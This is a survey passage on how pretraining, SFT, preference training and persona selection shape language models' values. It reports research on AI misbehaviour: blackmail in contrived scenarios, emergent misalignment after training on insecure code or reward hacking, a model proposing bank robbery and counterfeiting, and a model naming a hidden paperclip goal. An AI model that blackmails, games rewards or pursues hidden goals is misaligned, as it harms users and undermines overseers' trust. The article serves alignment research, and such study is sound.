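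Their explanation is that the two responses in an ordinary pair usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. DPO learns from the difference between the responses, so it learns little from anything they share. If both answers to a question about abortion are neutral, the model can learn to be more concise but learns almost nothing about which side to take.

To check this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supportive response as better in one condition and the opposing response as better in the other. The table gives the change in the probability of the favoured stance for Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

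| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

With clear preference pairs, DPO could make the same model support or oppose abortion. Bhatia and colleagues emphasise that DPO strengthens stances the SFT model already takes and moves the model only part of the way towards others. That describes the immigration results better than the abortion results, where DPO moved a mostly neutral model almost all the way in either direction.

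PPO changed the model's values very little, even with these pairs. The researchers attribute this to its KL penalty, and a smaller penalty did allow larger shifts, as the KL formula predicts. But the penalty here keeps the model close to the SFT model, so it preserves the values from SFT whether or not they came from the pretraining corpus. The researchers followed the recommended settings for each method, which gave DPO a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so some of DPO's apparent strength may come from larger steps.

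### Olmo 3 and Gemini, stage by stage

These were small experiments with chosen datasets. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows a released model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, through each stage of its training. At each stage, the study ranked the 265 values in its test. The ranking changed most during SFT on direct answers and during DPO, less during SFT on reasoning examples, and least during reinforcement learning.

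Olmo 3's SFT on reasoning used about 13 times as many tokens as its SFT on direct answers, yet the smaller set changed the ranking more, which counts against any argument that more data has more influence. The study suggests that reinforcement learning changed little because a program could verify all of its rewards. That explanation is incomplete, because Ettinger and colleagues report that a language model graded the answers in general conversation.

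Values didn't always change in the direction the developers would have wanted. Values connected with safety rose during SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and fell again during DPO. Preference training can lower safety by accident. In a separate run, the researchers trained the SFT model on pairs in which the better response was the more harmless one, and the model still became less safe, because even the better responses were less safe than what it would have written by itself. Since refusal affects many of the scores, the trace is stronger evidence about how readily Olmo 3 refuses than about 265 separate values.

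*SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, provides evidence about conduct. The team applied Gemini's SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pretraining, then compared them with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages. The tests covered choices in written dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, and cheating of any kind on a programming task, where the model had to optimise an algorithm timed by a script it could not edit. The team also checked responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts for unwanted behaviour.

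The SFT-only models and the production models behaved much alike across these tests, which surprised the team. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from "the combination of pretraining and SFT", and they don't extend the claim to other model families. One reader replied that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. The data can't rule that out, since this kind of training might change another company's models much more.

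### Traits inherited from the model that wrote the answers

Deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove it, although it should work if SFT gives a model its traits. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, investigates three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. *Teaching Claude Why* describes Anthropic's effort to train away the same kind of blackmail.

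Developers commonly have an existing model, the teacher, write the answers for SFT. The team kept the base model and 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data fixed and changed only the teacher. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Gemini 3 Flash acquired both the blackmail and the confusion about dates. These traits largely failed to appear when it was trained on Olmo 3's original answers, or on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Since the base model was the same each time, pretraining can't have fixed these traits. Distress, however, fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

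The team then looked for the examples responsible. The blackmail trait appeared when Gemini answered only 540 prompts that led to role-play and Olmo's teachers answered the rest, and it disappeared when the team swapped the teachers. The same was true of date confusion with 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. But deleting either group while Gemini answered everything else had almost no effect. Without those examples, the model has no guidance on that kind of prompt and seems to fall back on what Gemini's other answers imply, whereas replacement answers give it a different response to learn.

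Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found similar effects with openly available models:

- Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, already a trained assistant, blackmailed in about 5% of trials. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 4, which blackmailed almost every time, the rate was 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left it at 26%, and having another model rewrite the answers cut it to 8.7%.
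- Llama 3.2 3B learned to deny documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre from a Qwen model's answers to general prompts. It denied about 35% of the facts even after Conmy removed everything touching on China, which was only four prompts in 20,000. The untrained base model denied about 1%.

Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers brought the second figure down to around 5%.

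Anthropic had earlier described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from data with no visible connection to them. The effect failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Conmy's pairs came from different families, so something else must have carried the traits. Liu and colleagues saw political leanings pass between models in a similar way. They had partisan Llama models answer 5,000 questions from tests of general knowledge, mathematics or common sense, then trained smaller models from three families on the answers. Students of the more Democratic teachers were more Democratic than students of the more Republican ones, and the same pattern held for the education and religion groups in the study.

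### How much of this is pretraining?

This is strong evidence that post-training can set a model's values, but weaker evidence that pretraining leaves them undetermined. The SFT-only Gemini models had the same pretraining as the production models, so their similarity shows that the stages after SFT added little, but not how much pretraining and SFT each contributed. A reader asked the team for that breakdown, and the post doesn't include one. Bhatia and colleagues chose not to study pretraining. They used base models from two families but didn't vary the pretraining corpus while holding SFT fixed.

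A developer who trains on SFT answers written by another model may also import attitudes from that model's pretraining, much as a reward model can carry over biases from the language model it is built on. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's answers, for example. But not everything such answers pass on comes from pretraining. GPT-3.5's refusals look like a product of OpenAI's post-training, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher models' politics came from data that the researchers had mixed themselves.

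The result also depends on which model is trained. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on the same kind of Gemma answers that had made Nemotron blackmail, but the Qwen model blackmailed in at most 1% of trials. The reason is unclear.

Measurements of sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence, suggest that more than one stage of training contributes to it. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. They gave each model a short moral account, wrote a verdict as if the model had given it, and had the user disagree. In most histories, the models already gave way before post-training, and the tendency rose or fell by a median of 11 percentage points between the base model and the final model. In Olmo 3 7B, it jumped during midtraining, when instruction data was added.

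The researchers tried to predict which accounts each of six released models would give way on, using earlier versions of the model and allowing for verdicts that changed without any pressure. When the user stated an opposing opinion, predictions based on the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining error. Predictions based on the model's own version after DPO removed 85% to 98%, while those based on a model post-trained differently from the same base removed at most 44%. A base model's average behaviour can therefore resemble the finished assistant's even though post-training has changed how it responds to most individual questions.

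Pretraining may also supply relations between values that post-training then uses. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models towards single values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Training on about 5,000 SFT examples or 4,000 preference pairs per value consistently moved the models towards that value. They also compared the models' internal activity when applying 66 such values. Values that were close together in one model tended to be close together in the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. Different developers trained these base models, so shared structure in human writing is a natural explanation for the similarity, though overlapping synthetic data could also produce it.

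Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* is the most direct challenge to the post-training view. They trained the midtrained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 SFT examples, adjusting small added matrices instead of the whole network. The resulting model leaned liberal, set out both sides of a question and told users that their feelings were valid. The researchers then ranked the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The best ranking method did eliminate a harmful behaviour whose source the researchers had planted, so the ranking methods were not obviously at fault.

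Training on programming problems alone also produced the liberal lean and the both-sides framing, though solutions to coding exercises seem unlikely to teach a model politics. Refusal, by contrast, didn't increase with coding data, and removing the relevant examples did reduce it. Rosser and Lee suspect that SFT teaches refusal but mostly brings out the other habits, which the midtrained model already associates with being an assistant. When they looked only at the midtrained model's usable answers, most of its differences from the SFT model shrank or disappeared.

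They also consider the possibility that faint traces of each habit run through the whole SFT set. To investigate, they repeated the exercise on Olmo 3 before midtraining, when it had seen far less assistant-like text. That model needed four times as much training to act as a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same habits. Filtering worked somewhat better on it, especially for the phrase about valid feelings, which suggests that midtraining had supplied part of what SFT appeared to teach.

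## The view that pretraining supplies characters and post-training picks one

On a third view, a model learns during pretraining to write like many kinds of people, and learns which of their traits are connected. The examples in post-training then indicate which kind of person the assistant is. This view explains results such as the liberal lean that Rosser and Lee's model acquired from programming problems. If patient, well-organised answers to coding questions tend to come from a certain sort of person, training on such answers can bring out that person's politics too.

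### How the idea developed

Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author and use them to predict what comes next. "Simulators", an essay published the same year by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguishes the model (the simulator) from the characters it produces. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as engaged in role play, in which many characters remain possible and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

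Also in 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They had fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and found that this produced a capable assistant. The hypothesis made it plausible that a small amount of post-training works by selecting something the model already has, but it is about knowledge and format, so it doesn't by itself show where values come from.

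The essay "the void" (2025), by nostalgebraist, raised the difficulty that developers asked models to play a helpful AI assistant before any such assistant existed. The corpus therefore contained little about this character apart from science fiction, and the models had to fill in the rest.

Anthropic followed in February 2026 with *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate personas based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves. They don't claim the idea is original, but they add a survey of the evidence and a discussion of how much of a model's behaviour it can explain.

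### Predicting text by inferring who wrote it

Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and she doesn't know that he wants it himself. The model continued the story with David writing her a lukewarm reference. To predict this, it needed some representation of what each character knew and wanted. Predicting a forum thread or a speech also requires some representation of the speaker, because the next words depend on who is speaking.

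A persona, in the definition that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses, is the set of traits, values and style that stays the same across one speaker's documents. If z stands for a persona, x for the text so far and y for the continuation, the model's prediction is a weighted average over personas:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The first factor is the probability that persona z is writing, given the context. The second is the probability that this persona would write y. *R²A* (2026) gives an equivalent formula with an integral and calls the two factors persona selection and persona realisation. The formula describes the model's behaviour and doesn't require separate components inside the network. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) calls base models "persona mixture models" for the same reason.

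The context can completely change how likely each character is, which is why a base model continues a party manifesto from the manifesto's viewpoint. On this view, surveying a base model about its own opinions makes little sense, because without context the answers don't come from any particular character.

Post-training supplies information of a different kind. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y from the assistant, and so carries evidence about who the assistant is. If training worked as exact Bayesian updating, the weight on each persona after n examples would be

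$$p(z\mid D)\;\propto\; p(z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

where D is the set of examples and p(z) is the persona's weight before post-training. Personas that would probably have given the responses gain weight, and the others lose it.

### How a rare character can become dominant

Suppose a base model gives a 90% weight to the assistant being a careful programmer, 9.9% to a careless one and 0.1% to a malicious one. A developer then trains it on answers that contain a security flaw nobody asked for. The careful programmer would write such an answer 0.1% of the time, the careless one 5% and the malicious one 50%. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities and rescaling gives new weights, after one such answer, of about 14% for the careful programmer, 78% for the careless one and 8% for the malicious one.

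| Examples | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 9% | 91% |

After three examples, the character that began with a thousandth of the weight has almost all of it. This also changes answers on subjects the training never covered. If the malicious programmer gives harmful answers to 30% of ordinary questions and the other two characters never do, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.03% to 27%.

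If the user in each example had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three programmers would be about equally likely to write it. The examples would then give no evidence about which programmer the assistant is, and the weights would stay as they are in the first row, even though the model had trained on exactly the same code.

For any two personas a and b, the odds follow a simple rule:

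$$\log\frac{p(a\mid D)}{p(b\mid D)}=\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,a)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,b)}$$

This formula has the same form as the result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward adds to the base model's log-odds. But because it compares two characters, rather than two answers to one prompt as that result did, evidence from one topic changes the answers on all the others.

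The rule also shows why an attitude's frequency in the corpus is a poor guide to the assistant's behaviour. Frequency enters only through the first term, as a logarithm. In the example, each flawed answer multiplies the odds of the malicious programmer over the careless one by ten, so if malicious programmers were a thousand times rarer in the corpus, three more flawed answers would make up the difference. For opinions, the assistant's behaviour depends on which people in the corpus hold them. If 60% of all texts support a policy, but only 20% of texts by people who write like the assistant do, an assistant drawn from that group would express support about 20% of the time. The corpus still matters a great deal, because it determines which traits go together in the same person.

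The arithmetic shows the direction of the effect, but real training is less abrupt. Developers fine-tune on thousands of examples. Exact updating on that many would leave almost no uncertainty about the persona, yet the trained models usually behave badly in only a minority of answers. Marks and colleagues discuss the idea that fine-tuning amounts to updating on evidence, but they consider its strict form too strong.

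### Narrow training with broad effects

The example is based on a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm or control people in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on four models, with secure code as a control. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored how well aligned the answers were, from 0 to 100.

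| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores, so part of their drop came from fine-tuning itself. In every case, though, insecure code lowered scores much more.

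The effect also occurs without code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 user questions in each. Every dataset produced broad misalignment. One model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

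These wrong answers came from a language model with instructions to be wrong, so GPT-4o might have copied a bad character from the text. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the reasoning model o3-mini, which wrote its own answers and received only a score that was higher for bad advice. The model still became misaligned. A score contains too little information to describe a character, which suggests that the character was already available to the model. Some of the trained models also mentioned other identities in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

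Changing what the examples imply about the assistant changes the result, as in the worked example. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect did not appear when the insecure code had an educational purpose. Researchers have since developed this into a technique called inoculation prompting. They keep the bad responses but rewrite the prompts to ask for them, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The result is hard to explain if the model learns only from the content of the responses, because the responses are the same in both cases.

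The same logic applies when the training text only describes the assistant. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another group trained models to use outdated names for birds, and the models began to answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. This second result isn't misalignment, but it fits the idea that a model infers a speaker's whole character from one habit.

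*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a case closer to real development, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found emergent misalignment in models that had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. Standard alignment training made the models behave well in chat-like tests, but they still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts on its own over many steps. When the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad character, the broader misalignment disappeared. The persona view explains this last finding well. It explains the gap between chat and agentic tasks less well, because a single consistent character should behave alike in both. The gap is also a reason not to infer how a model will act from what it says in conversation.

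Stories about AI may influence the assistant more than their share of the corpus suggests, because the assistant is itself an AI. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Anthropic's post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded this. Marks and colleagues therefore favour adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

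### Characters in the model's internal activity

So far the evidence comes from what models write. If post-training selects a character from the corpus, researchers should also be able to find traces of that character inside the network.

Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity on its pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features. They then compared each feature's activity before and after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, and took the 1,000 features that had increased most. They added each of these to the activity of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, to see whether it caused bad behaviour.

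The feature with the strongest effect is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also gave early warning of misalignment, rising when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

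The opposite change happens to the assistant's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the feature whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. In ordinary chats, this feature is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in web text it responds to clear explanatory writing. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, so the original character had evidently not disappeared. Training can also bring it back easily. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with 35 small training steps on good answers about either code or health.

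#### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

A simpler method needs no second network. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then prompt it to show the opposite. They average the internal activity at one layer in each case, and the difference is the persona vector:

$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and found that the same vectors track changes in character from both prompts and fine-tuning. This is to be expected if fine-tuning selects among characters that a prompt can also call up.

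Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied many more characters by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collecting 1,200 answers for each. The main direction in which the roles differed was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers, consultants and the models' default assistant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other. They define the Assistant Axis as a model's average internal activity as the default assistant minus its average across the other roles.

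To test whether the axis predates post-training, the researchers took it from the finished Gemma and Llama models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from the corpus. The researchers also ran the finished Gemma's role-play answers through its base model and found that the roles differed along nearly the same main directions as in the finished model. Both tests relied on the finished models, the first for the direction and the second for the answers. Together they suggest that the distinction between these characters predates post-training, but not that a base model would play the assistant by default.

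Post-training doesn't remove the other characters. The three models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when a prompt assigned them a harmful persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a persona that hardly appears by default may still appear when a prompt asks for it. Lu and colleagues also saw models drift away from the assistant end of the axis without persona prompts, in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI. Keeping the models' activity within its normal range along the axis cut harmful answers to persona prompts by nearly 60% without hurting performance.

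#### Tracing the vectors back through pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined when these directions form. They searched 17 versions of Olmo 3 7B saved during pretraining for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. A base model doesn't follow instructions about how to behave, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description.

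Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, already worked. The method requires coherent text, so the directions may exist even earlier. The evil trait reached its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), but they could still steer the fully post-trained model.

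The effects are modest. In one comparison, steering raised the average score for evil from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. The results also hold less well in a second model, Apertus 8B, where vectors for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The claim about pretraining is too strong, because a model that can represent both malice and kindness has the material for either, and these vectors don't show which one it will express by default. In Olmo 3, steering towards evil and sycophancy became less effective at the preference optimisation stage, which suggests that post-training considerably influences the traits that users see.

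#### What kind of text brings a character out

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to connect these features to documents. They found features that cause misalignment in four open models, then ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated those features. The developers of the four models have not published their corpora, so the pages came from Olmo 3's corpus. High-ranking pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Many of these were not harmful in themselves.

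Fine-tuning on these pages did not make the model malicious, as it should have if a model simply adopted the attitudes in its training text. When the human text was lightly cleaned up and presented as answers to questions, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and the model that produced it was also incoherent 32% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training Gemma 3 27B on these produced misalignment in up to 10.4% of answers, with less than 10% incoherent. Questions and answers based on random pages produced misalignment in 4.0% of answers at the same learning rate, so the subject of the pages contributed.

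One explanation is that an answer in the assistant's own style is evidence about the assistant, while a page about a villain is not. If so, the corpus can contain any number of villains without making the assistant villainous. But the human text fit the format poorly, and a model that has become incoherent is a poor test of this explanation. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference. They also did not add or remove pages about villains during pretraining, which would be a more direct test.

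### Objections to the persona account

One criticism is that the account could explain almost any outcome. Most people who write insecure code are careless, and very few are malicious. If the trained models had merely become sloppy, supporters could have pointed to how rare malice is and counted that result as a success too. The worked example has the same weakness, because if the careless programmer introduced such flaws as often as the malicious one, the careless character would end up with about 99% of the weight and the model would stay harmless.

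Supporters can reply that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes, since every short piece of code contains a flaw. The result with bird names is also hard to interpret in more than one way, because few people alive today use those names. Still, nobody estimated the relevant probabilities in advance. Until someone does, emergent misalignment supports the general idea of selection more than any precise version of it.

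The evidence from inside the models may also be biased. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find them more often. The study of GPT-4o is especially prone to this bias because Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, where they expected the important features to form. The autoencoder could hardly have found a feature that only post-training creates. Other researchers have looked for such features and found some, mostly connected with refusals, false information and the chat format. In one study, these features made up less than 1% of the total. That gives the persona account some support, although a few features could still have a large effect on behaviour.

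Costa and Vicente doubt that fine-tuning only changes how likely a model is to play each character. If it did, a misaligned model should still be able to play the others as well as before. They had four models answer a moral-judgment questionnaire in 100 roles. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and the consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% on average across the four models. Training on secure code had a similar but smaller effect: GPT-4o gave extreme ratings 48% of the time, and consistency fell by 60% on average. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, but the extra damage from insecure code suggests that the characters themselves become cruder.

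A rival explanation, given in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, is that narrow training erodes the model's safety training. If that were the whole explanation, narrow training shouldn't make a model without safety training broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time at the start, in a few narrow areas. Training on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, much like the normal version, so erosion alone doesn't explain the effect.

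Models also do things that no human character would do. Models that can solve advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novelist who gives a character a false belief about the boiling point of water because the novelist holds it too. On their account, the Assistant is human-like, but the network sometimes simulates it badly. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it is also convenient, because its defenders can attribute any strange behaviour to bad simulation.

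### Aims outside any persona

A bigger question for safety is whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system tries to achieve. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure and describe a range of possibilities.

At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program. It has no aims of its own, so the developer only has to give the Assistant good values. At the other extreme, the model is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and could stop doing so in an unfamiliar situation. Researchers often picture this agent as a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. The Assistant could also be a role played by another human-like persona, or a helpful character in a story who later turns corrupt, even though its present intentions show no sign of this.

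Marks and colleagues describe a possibility between the extremes, a simple mechanism they call a router, which switches between personas. In their example, a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a person who lies about it, or it might switch, for questions on this subject, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, the user is misled even though no character is lying, and a search for dishonest traits in the Assistant would find nothing. Similarly, training for user engagement could teach the model to switch to whichever character kept the user talking, even though no single character had that goal.

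One experiment counts against the purest form of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss will decide its task. Heads means a problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to complete it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model usually favoured the outcome that Claude would prefer, while its base model gave each side about 50%. A pure predictor would not favour either side, because the text was the user's. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as the Assistant's. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text, and the experiment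 can't distinguish the two.

Long reinforcement learning is the most likely source of aims that don't belong to any persona. Networks that start from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character learned from human text. Marks and colleagues argue that assistants may be different because post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and because reusing an existing persona is an easier way to fit the training data than developing a new kind of agent.

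The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect this reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find that persona selection became a worse guide that year, though this is an impression, not a measurement. The Assistant might also drift gradually away from anything in the corpus while remaining recognisably the same character. Aims that arose this way would come from the reward, so a developer could do little about them by changing the pretraining text.

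## Whether attitudes follow their frequency in the corpus

The simplest way a corpus could set a model's values is through frequency. Attitudes would then be about as common in the model's answers as in the text on the same subject. The persona view predicts a looser link, because it treats the model as a mixture of speakers, in which an attitude's weight depends on who holds it. A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can compare the politics of the text with those of the model's answers.

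### Measuring the politics of a corpus

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, made this comparison for three model families whose corpora barely overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They drew random samples of roughly 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each pretraining and midtraining dataset, leaving out code and mathematics. They then used two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

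| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

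Every dataset leans left. The post-training data contains about half as much political text as the pretraining data, but its political text is much more one-sided.

These ratios depend on the classifier. On news articles that human experts had rated, it found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher. They could also be lower, because the classifier's instructions list "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning wording, although that is the ordinary legal name of the tax.

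As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news sites the political documents came from. Of the documents they could match to a site with a known leaning, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning sites. But 74 of the 94 sites on their list (79%) are classed as left-leaning, so the check adds little evidence.

To measure the models, they used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. Each statement came in six wordings and with 12 different instructions, and the model answered each combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The researchers averaged these into a score from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour) on eight policy issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini labelled the stance of the documents on the same issues, and each corpus received a comparable score:

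$$S=\frac{\text{supporting documents}-\text{opposing documents}}{\text{supporting documents}+\text{opposing documents}}$$

Across seven pairings of a model with data it had trained on, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88. Olmo 3's base model correlated at 0.91 with its midtraining data, and the SFT version at 0.96 with the SFT data. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88. Pythia had the lowest correlation, 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relation. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, which could hide a real relation. Five of the seven pairings involve Olmo 3, so the average mostly describes one model family.

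Olmo 3's stances kept the same direction at every stage and changed only in strength. Ceron and colleagues interpret this as evidence that pretraining had already established the match between data and answers. If so, it supports the corpus view, since a lean that exists before post-training can't come from it. But Olmo 3's base model was trained on assistant-like text during midtraining, so Falcon 2 is better evidence.

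### What eight issues can show

The correlations are imprecise because they cover only eight issues, and the rise from 0.91 in the base model to 0.96 in the SFT version could easily be due to chance. The usual method for comparing two correlations converts each to z = arctanh(r), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), or about 0.45 when n is 8. The rise is a difference of 0.42 in z, and the standard error of that difference would be 0.63 if the two correlations were independent.

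A correlation also doesn't measure whether the model's scores are the same size as the corpus's. If a model's score on every issue were a tenth of the corpus's score, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation shows that the model's answers are more favourable to the policies that its corpus favours more, but not that a 60% majority in the text becomes a 60% majority in the answers.

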